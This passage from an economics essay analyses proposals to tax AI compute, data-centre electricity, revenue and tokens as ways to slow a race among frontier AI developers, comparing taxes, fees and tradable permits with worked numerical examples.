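The audits could still reduce danger if they led companies to do more safety research. But if all three developers raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they also raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The same safety effort under a common rule would cut the chance to 4%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly 26–34% of the benefit. Gan does not measure how well the audits would work.

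A promise to slow down would also achieve little if only one developer kept it. When one adopts the common-rule pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would achieve. UChicago Harris is more hopeful about such commitments. It reports that rivals should slow down in response to a credible one and that all of them may end up better off.

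In Gan's model, developers would also slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, they would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

The accord's audits might one day be the basis for the discount that Jensen suggests. A tax office would first need a common standard for passing them.

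### A fee on cooperation

Kapelko proposes a corrective fee that developers would pay voluntarily. A regulator would act as a matchmaker, pairing developers that could gain by sharing compute, data or research findings. Such deals speed up development, so the regulator would charge a fee equal to the extra damage it expects and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The formula for the fee is

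λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

Here λ is how fast safety research progresses, τ is the time until deployment, and D is the damage from a catastrophe. The gain from cooperation is k, so k = 1.02 means that the deal adds 2% to the two developers' combined value. The rate at which that value grows anyway is μ. The first part of the formula is the safety lost for each year that deployment is brought forward, and the last part is how far the deal brings it forward.

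For example, suppose that λ and μ are both 0.2 a year, deployment is five years away, and two developers worth $500bn each can gain 2% by cooperating. The deal brings deployment forward by about ten weeks and makes a catastrophe 1.5 percentage points more likely. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the fee is $14.7bn. Together the developers gain $20bn, so they would pay the fee if arranging the deal themselves would cost more.

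If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the fee rises to $147bn and the developers refuse the deal. That is the right outcome because the deal would do so much harm, but it leaves the regulator with no money for research. Kapelko expects large developers to accept any reasonable fee, which seems plausible only if the cost of the catastrophe is fairly small compared with the developers' own value. The fee also leaves the existing race untaxed, since a developer that works alone pays nothing.

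Another weakness, which Kapelko acknowledges, is that some alignment research also makes models more capable. If enough of the money goes to such work, the programme speeds up the race, and arranging more deals makes matters worse. Kapelko proves that the fund eventually ends the situation in which developers race at an expected loss, but only if the research it pays for adds little to capability.

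### Why a flat rate works better for carbon

A carbon tax can charge everyone the same rate because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The harm from a unit of compute depends on who uses it and when. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability may add a lot of risk, while one that trains a similar model a year later may add very little. Fudenberg and Koh assume an extreme version of this, in which only the leader's technology affects the danger. A flat rate per unit of compute, set to match the average harm, would then charge the leader too little and the followers too much.

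Followers still cause harm if their progress pushes the leader to go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when a rival's technology improves, a firm's incentive to improve its own rises or stays the same. Taxing followers could therefore slow the leader.

Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month race. Even allowing for the growth in compute, the danger per unit of research compute is then about six times as high in those months as in the first 15. Earlier research contributes to the danger by bringing the final stage closer, but a single tax rate for the whole race would still be hard to justify.

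Extra compute also speeds up a developer less if it is already moving fast. When half of its compute goes to research, another percentage point brings its arrival forward by 0.11 months. At a share of 8%, the same increase brings it forward by about 0.9 months, according to Gan's formula.

A government could instead tax only training that exceeds the largest run so far, at a rate that rises with the excess. The tax would then fall on the developer that advances the frontier. Developers would also have a reason to stay just below the threshold, which would rise each time one of them paid to exceed it.

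A carbon tax is attractive mainly because it lets millions of emitters find the cheapest ways to cut emissions, which no regulator could work out for them. That advantage is much smaller with only a handful of frontier developers, and a government might find it easier to cap their research compute or require a permit for each large training run.

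## Proposals to tax computing power

American politicians have shown more interest in taxing data centres than in capping or licensing training runs. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists ten possible taxes on data centres and two on chips. Most proposals made in 2026 are meant to raise money for workers, public services or communities near data centres, but a few supporters want to slow AI down, mainly to give workers time to adjust.

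### Proposals in Congress and the press

In *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren proposes a federal excise tax on the energy that data centres use. She names no rate but would charge bigger data centres more and spend the money on health care, education and support for people who lose their jobs. She also wants America to stay competitive in the AI race, so the tax is not meant to slow AI development. By November, she and Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee from 2027, had released a draft that would tax data centres' gross receipts instead, according to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) lists the rate as undecided.

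A House bill by Andrea Salinas would tax energy, charging data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76bn a year for purposes such as affordable housing and public lands. In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would instead put a price on "computational processing" to pay for a trust fund for workers and communities, as described in his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

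Outside Congress, the economist and Nobel laureate Simon Johnson told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax was a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". The economist Brian Albrecht, who opposes the tax, quotes Johnson in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). Albrecht also names the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang as a supporter, and interprets a tweet by the investor John Arnold as concern about how the gains from AI will be shared. These suggestions, made in interviews and posts, have no settled tax base or payer. According to Business Report's summary of the Journal article, people who have discussed the tax, including Yang and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, disagree about whether it should redistribute wealth, slow automation or pay for social services.

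### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia already has such a tax. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centre operators 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use between July 2026 and the end of June 2028. The tax also covers electricity they generate themselves, so a developer cannot avoid it by installing its own gas turbines. If several companies share a data centre, whoever pays the electricity bill pays the tax, so a developer that rents computing power may bear it only through higher rent.

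The state had collected $25m by mid-October, and officials expected at least $90m for the first two months once slower payments arrived, according to WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026). At that pace, the tax would raise about $540m a year for education and health care.

Virginia keeps at most $600m a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* infers from the refund and the expiry date that legislators wanted to balance the budget, not to discourage data centres. Refunds begin when data centres use about 54.5bn kilowatt-hours a year. Above that level, and ignoring administrative costs, an operator's final bill is

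$600m × (its own electricity use)/(all data centres' electricity use).

If the total is 60bn kilowatt-hours, operators pay an average of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. An operator that uses a fifth of the total pays 0.8 cents for its next kilowatt-hour, because using more raises its share of the bill. Each operator therefore still has a reason to save electricity, although the industry pays no more in total when it expands.

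Virginia's tax is too small to have much effect on a race. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) values an Nvidia H100 chip at $30,000. If the chip loses a quarter of its value in a year, draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and runs all year on electricity that costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip and its electricity cost about $8,500 a year. The tax adds $135, or 1.6%. The rate would have to be about 35 cents per kilowatt-hour to match the 50% spending tax that the BIS baseline implied in the simple contest. Even the 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour that Hebous and Vernon-Lin proposed in 2024 to curb data centres' emissions (cited in Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would add only 7.5%.

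Virginia also exempts data centres' servers and software from its 5.3% sales tax. Operators bought $33.2bn of exempt equipment and software in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. The exemption costs the state nearly $2bn a year, about three times as much as the new electricity tax can raise. The state Senate wanted the exemption to end in 2027 but settled for the electricity tax, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). A legislative review in November estimated that each dollar of the exemption brought back 22 cents in state taxes, as Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports. That estimate excludes the property taxes that data centres pay to cities and counties.

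Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, points to a further difficulty in that Virginia may now have a financial interest in more data centres. A state that funds health insurance by taxing their electricity use would lose revenue if the tax reduced that use, at least until collections pass the $600m limit.

### Taxing chips or taxing what they produce

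*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes two taxes that are both called a "compute tax". One is levied on the stock of computing equipment, which makes it a tax on capital. The other is levied on the flow of output from that equipment, such as text and images, and is a tax on consumption if only final users pay it.

To raise money once AI has replaced much human labour, Korinek and Lockwood prefer the tax on output, with an exemption for business customers, because it does not discourage investment. They would keep taxes on chips mainly for a later stage, when autonomous AI systems own much of the economy's capital and use a growing share of its resources for purposes other than human consumption.

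The output tax would be a weak way to slow a race for the same reason. Suppose a developer spends $10bn on training and sells $12bn of AI services to businesses and $3bn to consumers. A 20% tax on its training compute costs it $2bn. A 20% output tax that exempts sales to businesses raises only $0.6bn and leaves the price of training unchanged. Albrecht adds that an output tax with this exemption is a sales tax and should not be called a compute tax.

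Virginia's tax shows that the distinction between stock and flow is not enough to judge a tax. Electricity is a flow, but the companies that pay the tax mostly use the electricity to produce something else, so in Korinek and Lockwood's framework the tax has the same drawback as a tax on chips.

### The case against taxing an input

Albrecht's main objection rests on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They proved that a government that can tax final goods freely should not tax what businesses buy from one another, even if it needs revenue and wants to reduce inequality.

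Suppose a drug company can screen some molecules with $100 of computing or $120 of laboratory work. A 30% compute tax raises the cost of computing to $130, so the company uses the laboratory. The job now takes $20 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would have raised money without changing how the company made it.

Albrecht thinks the damage compounds along a supply chain, as when a 10% tariff on imported car parts becomes an effective tax of 30% on the car. This claim seems too strong for a tax that the government charges once. If computing makes up a fifth of a weather service's costs, a 10% compute tax raises its total costs by 2%. The damage would compound only if several companies in the chain paid the tax on their own computing.

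The second result is named after Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, who found in the 1980s that the best tax on capital is zero in the long run. A tax on the return to saving grows heavier the longer somebody saves. If savings earn 5% a year and a 40% tax reduces this to 3%, a saver has 2% less after one year than without the tax, and 44% less after 30. Albrecht would apply the rule in the short run as well, and argues that workers pay much of the tax through lower wages when investors can easily move their capital. Not all economists accept the zero-tax rule. Korinek and Lockwood mention that Peter Diamond himself, with Emmanuel Saez, recommended taxing capital income in 2011.

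Albrecht also suggests that the right tax might be negative. Chip makers may learn from one another's production, which lowers everybody's costs. AI computing may also be a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which leads to inventions in many industries that its makers didn't plan and aren't paid for. Both would be spillovers, which Bloom and colleagues estimate can be large in ordinary corporate research. But Albrecht does not call for a subsidy. Much of the learning may stay inside Nvidia, and Albrecht distrusts arguments from externalities in general because people can use them to justify either a tax or a subsidy.

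### What the result on inputs assumes

Diamond and Mirrlees's result applies to an economy where prices already reflect all costs, so it does not settle whether a corrective tax is justified. If the drug company's $100 of computing also does $30 of harm to other people, the job costs society $130 with computing and $120 in the laboratory. The 30% tax still makes the company switch to the laboratory, but the switch now saves society $10.

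Korinek and Lockwood's recommendations for today's economy include taxing negative externalities, but they say their paper covers only taxes that raise money, not those that would correct the harms of AI development, including risks to human survival. Their preference for taxing output therefore doesn't count against a corrective tax on training. They also cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz arguing that a government should discourage some labour-replacing technology if redistributing income afterwards is costly, even though this makes production less efficient. That argument would support Johnson's proposal better than it would support a tax on the AI race.

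The result on capital is open to a similar reply, because it assumes that society earns as much as the investor does on the last dollar invested. That is wrong when part of the investor's return comes at rivals' expense. The drug company's computing probably takes little from anyone else, so Albrecht's objection still holds for that company.

### Lost productivity and moves abroad

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues mainly that the tax would slow productivity growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects American productivity to grow by only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s, and ITIF hopes that AI will close part of the gap. ITIF argues that a compute tax would make AI more expensive for companies that use it to develop drugs, forecast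 the weather or detect fraud, and that small companies would find the higher cost hardest to bear.

This is a good argument against a high tax on all computing. It is weaker against a tax aimed at the AI race, because AI can be enormously valuable overall even if the last few billion dollars of a training budget add little.

ITIF also expects the tax to drive investment abroad, so that global development would continue at much the same speed but America would lose its lead. Developers already look for sites outside the United States. Brazil and Mexico have recently become popular, and the United Arab Emirates has long competed for this investment. The Tax Foundation, another think tank in Washington, raises a similar concern about plans to end tax breaks for data centres, because those plans would not cover American companies' investment in other countries.

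ITIF's two objections partly conflict. If developers train the same models in Mexico, American companies can still use them over the internet and lose little productivity. The tax can greatly harm productivity only if it slows AI down.

Moving training abroad can also turn tax revenue into waste. Suppose that the three developers in the earlier contest buy only compute and that training abroad costs them 15% more. A 33⅓% American tax then leads all of them to move. Under the contest formula, each buys computing that would cost $17.4bn at home before tax and pays an extra $2.6bn to train abroad. Had they stayed, each would have bought $15bn of computing and paid $5bn in tax. Each developer spends $20bn in both cases, but when they move, the government collects nothing and the race uses as many resources as it would without a tax.

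The extra cost of moving computing elsewhere limits how high a useful tax rate can be. At 1.6%, Virginia's tax is probably too small to justify moving a data centre to another country, although building the next one in a neighbouring state is easier. The United States could also tax computing that American developers rent abroad, but it would need their records from foreign data centres, and foreign developers would remain outside the tax.

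### Taxing all computing or only training

A tax on all computing mostly falls on people who are not in the race. Suppose that a fifth of spending on computing goes into racing, where each dollar does 50 cents of harm, and the rest does none. If all buyers respond to price linearly and equally strongly, the best single rate is the average harm, 10%. It removes only a fifth of the loss from the race. A 50% rate would match the harm racers do, but it would cost the other users four times as much as it saved.

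A tax limited to AI is difficult to draft. Utilities already meter data centres' electricity, but Faivre and Cen point out that it is much harder to say which part of it serves AI. They ask whether a search engine's electricity should count when its results later help to train a model. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Mark Warner's bill to end a tax break for AI data centres covers any centre that uses at least 20% of its capacity for AI. A centre at 19% would keep the whole tax break, so owners would have a reason to spread AI work across several buildings. Virginia's law avoids this problem by covering nearly all large data centres except those that mainly provide internet access or communications.

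Leahey (2026) points out that Kelly's bill defines a unit of computational processing as 10 kilobytes of data, but the amount of data is a poor measure of the amount of computing. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a large model uses about 800 trillion operations for a question and answer totaling 750 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Those tokens amount to about 3 kilobytes of text, less than one unit. Copying a one-gigabyte film takes almost no computing but would count as 100,000 units.

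A tax on training compute alone would spare the drug company and most other users. But developers could then get the same results by hiring more researchers, looking for better algorithms, training on the output of a rival's model, or letting a finished model reason for longer on each question, which counts as inference rather than training. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, note that the tax would also raise less revenue as training became more efficient.

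Bornstein and Bedi see DeepSeek as an example of such switching. American export rules kept the best chips from Chinese companies, and DeepSeek responded with methods that let it match leading models at a fraction of the computing cost. The export rules are not a tax, and one company's success doesn't establish how easily others would switch. But the case suggests that more expensive compute can lead to better algorithms, which soon reach competitors too. That would be a benefit if the tax is meant to reduce wasted spending, but a danger if it is meant to slow AI development.

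### An example of switching

Suppose that each of the three developers divides its $20bn equally between compute and researchers. A tax on training compute multiplies the price of compute by p. If the developer must always use the two in equal amounts, the cost of a unit of research rises to

(1 + p)/2

times its old level. Now suppose instead that it can switch easily, so that a 1% rise in the relative price of compute makes it use 3% less compute for each researcher. The cost of research then rises only to

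1/√(½ + ½/p²)

times its old level. As before, each developer's total outlay stays at $20bn, tax included. The table is an original calculation in billions of dollars per developer, and the last column shows what the research would have cost without a tax.

| | Compute | Researchers | Tax | Research done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 33⅓% tax, no switching | 8.6 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 17.1 |
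| 33⅓% tax, easy switching | 5.4 | 12.8 | 1.8 | 17.7 |
| 200% tax, no switching | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 200% tax, easy switching | 0.7 | 18 | 1.3 | 14.9 |

At the lower rate, switching makes little difference to the race. Compute falls by almost half, but research falls by only 12%. At the higher rate, the tax would halve research if developers couldn't switch. With easy switching, it cuts research by a quarter, and no rate could cut it by more than 29%, because a developer would rather stop using the taxed compute altogether.

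Gordon and Patel argue that slowing AI and raising revenue are conflicting goals. In this contest, a tax does both, because each developer's total outlay is fixed and any tax it pays reduces what it spends on racing. With a 200% tax, a developer that can easily switch away from computing power still uses $18.7bn of resources for research that would have cost $14.9bn before the tax.

The example probably exaggerates how easily developers could replace compute with researchers at high tax rates. Few people can do frontier research, so if all three developers tried to hire 80% more of them, much of the money would go into higher salaries. The new researchers would also need compute. Training on a rival's output is a cheaper way to avoid the tax, but only followers can do it, so the tax would fall most heavily on the leader.

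### Caps and tradable permits

A government could fix the amount of computing and let companies trade permits to use it, instead of setting a price. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system to reduce emissions and help smaller companies. It covers only inference, because they fear a cap on training would damage research.

In their model, a company chooses how many operations x to carry out. Each costs a, and more operations improve the result, with a remaining loss of 1/x^k. Without permits, the company chooses

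x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If the company can sell an unused permit for b, each operation effectively costs it a + b instead of a, so the permit price works like a tax. With k = 1 and a and b both 0.01, the company cuts its operations from 10 to about 7.1, as it would under a 100% tax.

This result assumes that each company has a fixed number of permits, but under the proposed rule a company that computes more receives more permits. Each company would get free permits equal to the number of operations it carries out multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per operation. If a company exactly meets the benchmark, the new permits cover the extra electricity and expansion costs it nothing under the scheme. If it uses 10% less electricity than the benchmark, it gains from every additional operation because it can sell the leftover permits. Bornstein and Bedi chose free permits to keep companies from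 moving abroad, which they call "AI leakage". Their system rewards efficiency but does not fix the total number of permits, and a government that wanted to slow a race would need a fixed total for training.

Suppose a government caps the three developers' combined spending on compute at $45bn. If it auctions the permits and each developer ignores its effect on the others' purchases, a permit for one dollar of compute sells for 33 cents and the outcome is the same as under the 33⅓% tax. If the government gives each developer a third of the permits for free, each makes a profit of $15bn instead of $10bn, just as if the three had privately agreed to limit their spending to the same level.

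With only three buyers, a developer could use permits to gain on its rivals, since each one it buys leaves one fewer for them. If it takes this into account, another dollar of compute is worth $2 to it, not $1.33, and it would pay up to $1 for the permit. It might even buy permits it didn't need, to keep them from a competitor, so the government would probably have to limit how many one company could hold.

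A tax and a cap differ most when the government is unsure how much developers will want to spend. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 which is better. Let c be how fast the value of another unit of compute to developers falls as they use more, b how fast the harm from another unit rises, and s² the variance of the government's error about the value. If both change in straight lines, the advantage of a tax over a cap is

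s²(c − b)/(2c²).

A tax is better than a cap if c is larger than b, and a cap is better if b is larger. A tax leaves the amount of compute uncertain, which matters most when a little too much is very harmful. A cap leaves the price uncertain, which matters most when a shortage would quickly become expensive.

In the three-developer contest, a 33⅓% tax holds total spending to $45bn if the prize is $90bn. If the prize turns out to be $180bn, developers spend $90bn under the same tax. A cap would keep spending at $45bn, and the price of a permit would rise from 33 cents to $1.67. If the prize is only $45bn, developers spend $22.5bn under the tax, while the cap has no effect because they would spend $30bn without it.

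The harm from business stealing probably rises gradually with spending, which favours a tax. If the danger of a catastrophe rises sharply once models pass some level of ability, that favours a cap on training. This happens in Gan's scenario, where most of the danger falls in the last three months. The case for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where that level is, because the expected harm then rises more smoothly. But a discovery that makes training more profitable may also make it more dangerous, and a fixed tax would then allow more compute just when it did the most harm.

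## Proposals to tax revenue and tokens

A government can tax what AI developers sell instead of metering their computing power. Ramzanali lists an AI revenue tax, a token tax and a digital services tax among 34 options, and expects AI companies and their business customers to pay them. These taxes would raise money from the start because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have sales, even though they make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

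A digital services tax usually takes a percentage of what a country's residents pay for online services. A token tax falls on the units of text a model processes, although in the main proposals it is also a percentage tax.

### How a token tax would work

In *Position*, Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose the most detailed design, a token tax. It is a surcharge on the use of a model at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, a developer that bills $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. Only final users' purchases would count, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would not be taxed. Companies with revenue below a threshold would pay nothing. The revenue would go to the country where the user is, so a developer would gain nothing by moving its servers to a tax haven. The tax is meant to replace lost wage taxes and reduce inequality. Irwin and colleagues consider it an advantage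 that the tax would do little to discourage innovation.

The cloud company that runs the model would calculate the tax and report it to the government. It would first check the developer's token count against its own logs. If that failed, it would charge a "norm" rate based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model produces its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the first two methods work. A developer could split the same text into fewer tokens, secretly run a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning. Google would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be checking its own models.

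Much of this machinery is unnecessary for the tax that Irwin and colleagues define. That tax is 10% of the user's bill, so a tax office can calculate it from the bill, as it does for any sales tax. It needs to count tokens only if the tax is a fixed amount per token, or if the user pays nothing.

The same confusion affects their case against taxing computing operations. They argue that if a developer learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations collects half as much, while a token tax collects the same. A token tax does collect the same if it is a fixed amount per token, but a tax of 10% of the bill also collects half as much if competition halves the price.

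A fixed tax per token has a worse problem, because it grows relative to the price as prices fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of a $10 price, but after one such fall the price is 5 cents and the tax is 20 times the price. National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* adds that less efficient models use far more tokens for the same task, so the tax would depend more on the customer's choice of model than on the value of the work.

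Korinek and Lockwood propose collecting token taxes and digital services taxes from final users through existing sales or value-added taxes. They show that a consumption tax with a constant rate does not distort the choice between spending now and saving for later, because it takes the same share of spending every year. But their proof covers a tax on all consumption. A tax on AI services alone makes AI less rewarding than other investments. This is a drawback when the goal is to raise revenue, but it is the purpose of a corrective tax. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* describes Korinek as "of Anthropic", an AI developer.

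### The rates on offer

Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a large AI company would pay the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates. Both rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%, and the money would pay for public jobs.

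Some executives have suggested similar taxes. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, floated a 3% tax on revenue from model use and called it reasonable even though it was against his economic interest. Bill Gates called for taxes on tokens and robots, and Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said it would pay a 10% tax on its token use. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed taxes linked to automated labour.

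These rates are too low to slow a race much. In the three-developer contest, a 3% revenue tax reduces each developer's spending from $20bn to $19.4bn, and a 10% tax to $18bn. If Irwin and colleagues' 10% tax applied only to revenue from consumers, and that was a fifth of all revenue, each developer would spend $19.6bn. The BIS baseline implied a rate of about 33% in the same contest.

Cato Institute (2026) objects that a revenue tax of a few percent can take a company's entire profit. A 3% tax takes a tenth of the profit of a company that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue, and all the profit of one that keeps 3 cents. This is a sound argument about fairness, but it is less persuasive against a corrective tax, because a developer may have a thin margin as a result of spending so much on racing. However, a cloud company that rents out servers at a thin margin may not be racing at all.

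### Taxes that last and taxes that don't

A developer pays for training before the new model earns anything, so the tax rate it expects when the revenue arrives matters more to it than today's rate. Suppose a third of the $90bn prize arrives within three years and the rest later, with all amounts discounted to today's value. The table is an original calculation for a 25% revenue tax.

| | Part of the prize that developers expect to be taxable | Spending, each |
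|---|---|---|
| Tax starts now and lasts | All | $15bn |
| Even chance of repeal after three years | Two-thirds | $16.7bn |
| Certain repeal after three years | One-third | $18.3bn |
| Tax starts in three years and lasts | Two-thirds | $16.7bn |

If the new model earned nothing until after the repeal, the tax would not reduce spending. It could even speed up the race, because a developer can use its chips either to serve current customers or to train its next model. A lasting tax takes the same share of what each use earns, while a temporary one takes only from current sales, so the developer would move some chips to training. A developer might also give its product away until the repeal to build a customer base it could charge later.

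A tax that starts in three years slows spending before it raises any revenue. It also gives developers a reason to release models early and earn what they can before the tax begins.

A temporary revenue tax does slow a race in one way. A start-up that funds training from current sales and cannot borrow more has less to spend while the tax lasts, though the tax would hardly affect Google.

The effect of a spending tax depends much less on what developers expect. They pay it when they buy, so a 33⅓% tax can cut this year's spending to $15bn even if everybody expects Congress to repeal it next year. Some would postpone purchases, as yacht buyers did in 1991, but a developer that waits a year may lose its place to a rival that buys now.

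Developers would have reason to doubt that a revenue tax would last. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to revoke their digital services taxes, and they suggest that countries resist such pressure together. Casar's bill would let the Treasury suspend the tax in extraordinary national emergencies, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill tracker PRIA. A future administration might decide that competition with China is such an emergency.

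The bill's jobs programme could make the tax harder to repeal, because the workers and local governments that depended on the money would object. Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, instead proposes setting the money aside and deciding later how to use it. That makes the tax easier to introduce, but gives fewer people a reason to defend it.

Linking the rate to unemployment also makes the bill a stronger brake than its 3% starting rate implies. Suppose the rate stays at 3% if AI disappoints but rises to 15% if AI puts many people out of work, and that the second case accounts for four-fifths of the prize's expected value. The tax then takes 12.6% of the prize on average, and each developer spends $17.5bn. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, support an adaptive tax for a different reason. They find that a fixed AI tax suited to a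 world where AI replaces workers does great damage if AI instead makes workers more productive, and that a fixed subsidy has the opposite problem.

### What a tax on sales misses

Free products bring in no revenue, but they can win customers and provide feedback that improves the next model. The token calculation in Casar's bill might cover them. PRIA describes the base as the fair market value of the tokens a company processes, which would include free use, but Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes it as the value of the tokens companies sell, which would exclude free use.

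Even on the broader reading, free use adds to the tax only if it brings the total value of tokens above one and a half times revenue, because the token rate is 2% and the revenue rate is 3%. A developer that sells $10bn of services and gives away $4bn more owes $300m, the same as if it gave away nothing. If it gives away $8bn, it owes $360m.

Casar told The New York Times (*The A.I. Token Tax*) that charging the higher of the two amounts stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. But a tax on the tokens' market value prevents this on its own. If a company makes its tokens twice as long, it sells half as many at twice the value each, so the tax stays the same.

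A developer's internal use of its models is harder to tax and matters more to the race, since developers use their own models to build better ones. No sale takes place when a researcher at Anthropic asks Claude to write code. The bill's rules on affiliates address a different problem, companies selling cheaply to their own subsidiaries. A tax on all tokens processed would cover internal use in principle, but the bill exempts some research.

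AI can also bring in revenue through other products. A better model may increase Google's advertising revenue or lead a company to rent more of Microsoft's servers. If Microsoft sells office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month, it can attribute $5 or $15 of the price to AI, and the tax office has no obvious way to prove it wrong. It is also unclear whose revenue to count when a developer sells through another company's cloud, because either company may book the full sale.

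These gaps would favour large companies with other businesses. Suppose two of the three developers sell AI directly and pay a 25% revenue tax, while the third earns its whole reward through untaxed advertising. Spending shifts towards the third, as it did when a spending tax did not cover a foreign developer. The two taxed developers' profits fall from $10bn each to about $5bn, while the third's rises to $18.6bn. Ramzanali's list includes a tax on surveillance advertising, which might close part of the gap, but it would also fall on advertising platforms that are not in the race.

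Models that anyone can download and run are also difficult to tax. A company that runs one on its own machines buys no tokens, and no cloud provider sees how it uses the model. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that reports how its owner uses it, each of which would be a major project. Under Casar's bill, the company that deploys a downloadable model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This rule might cover an employer that lays off 50 people and installs a model, but it would be much harder to enforce against one that hires fewer people over the next five years.

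If customers could switch to a free model that they can download untaxed, a leading developer would have to bear more of the tax itself instead of passing it on to them. Leading would become less profitable, which would slow the leaders, but they would also lose some business to publishers of the free models, including Chinese companies.

### When the seller already charges too much

So far, the size of the tax has depended only on how developers compete for customers, but the price customers pay afterwards also matters. A seller with few rivals charges well above its running costs, so some people who would have paid enough to cover those costs go without. A tax on its sales raises the price further.

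Jackson and Kanik (2026) find that a monopoly producer of AI restricts its use and slows its effect on the economy, and that the best tax policy differs from the one for a competitive market. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) considers a different externality, in which AI output degrades the data that later models learn from. It recommends a tax if the AI market is competitive and a subsidy if it is concentrated, because a concentrated industry already restricts AI use too much.

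An invented example shows how the two problems work in opposite directions. Suppose the three developers compete to become the only seller of a service that costs $2 per million tokens to run. Nobody would pay $10, and demand rises in a straight line as the price falls. The winner maximises its profit by charging $6, and sells half as much as it would at $2. If its profit is $90bn, the lost sales would have been worth $45bn more to customers than they would have cost to provide.

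A 25% revenue tax raises the price to $6.33 and reduces use by 8%. The loss from missing sales grows from $45bn to about $53bn. The winner's profit falls by more than a quarter, to $57bn, because the tax also applies to revenue that only covers running costs. Each developer therefore cuts its spending on the race from $20bn to $12.6bn, which saves $22bn in total.

The 25% tax saves $22bn of spending on racing but loses society about $8bn of useful service. That is worthwhile if the racing was pure waste, but not if each dollar of it brought society more than about 65 cents. In the BIS baseline, on the assumptions used earlier, the last dollar brought a benefit of about 67 cents, and earlier dollars brought more. At that level of waste, the tax would do more harm than good, although a much lower rate could still help.

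A tax of about 59% on training alone would slow this race just as much and leave the price at $6, because the winner has already paid for training when it sets its price. Where sellers have market power, this is an advantage over a revenue tax, as long as developers can't easily switch to untaxed ways of improving their models.

A subsidy, the textbook remedy for the high price, would make the race much worse. To bring the price down to $2, the government would have to pay the winner $8 per million tokens, or $360bn in total. Customers would get the $45bn of missing value, but the prize would quadruple, and each developer would spend $80bn to win it.

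Shim and Koh (2026), in *Taxing AI?*, examine a related conflict between correcting monopoly and limiting unemployment. In their model, a monopolist supplies AI that can replace workers, and people who lose their jobs need time to find new ones. When the model is calibrated, fully correcting the monopoly greatly increases AI production and output, but it requires much more tax revenue and raises unemployment. The best level of AI production therefore lies between what the market would produce and what a planner would choose. Whether reaching that level requires a tax or a subsidy depends on which is larger, the harm from monopoly or the difficulty of finding work.

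Shim and Koh model a monopolist with no rivals. If developers had to compete to become the monopolist, the case for a subsidy would be weaker, because they would spend part of the subsidy on that competition.

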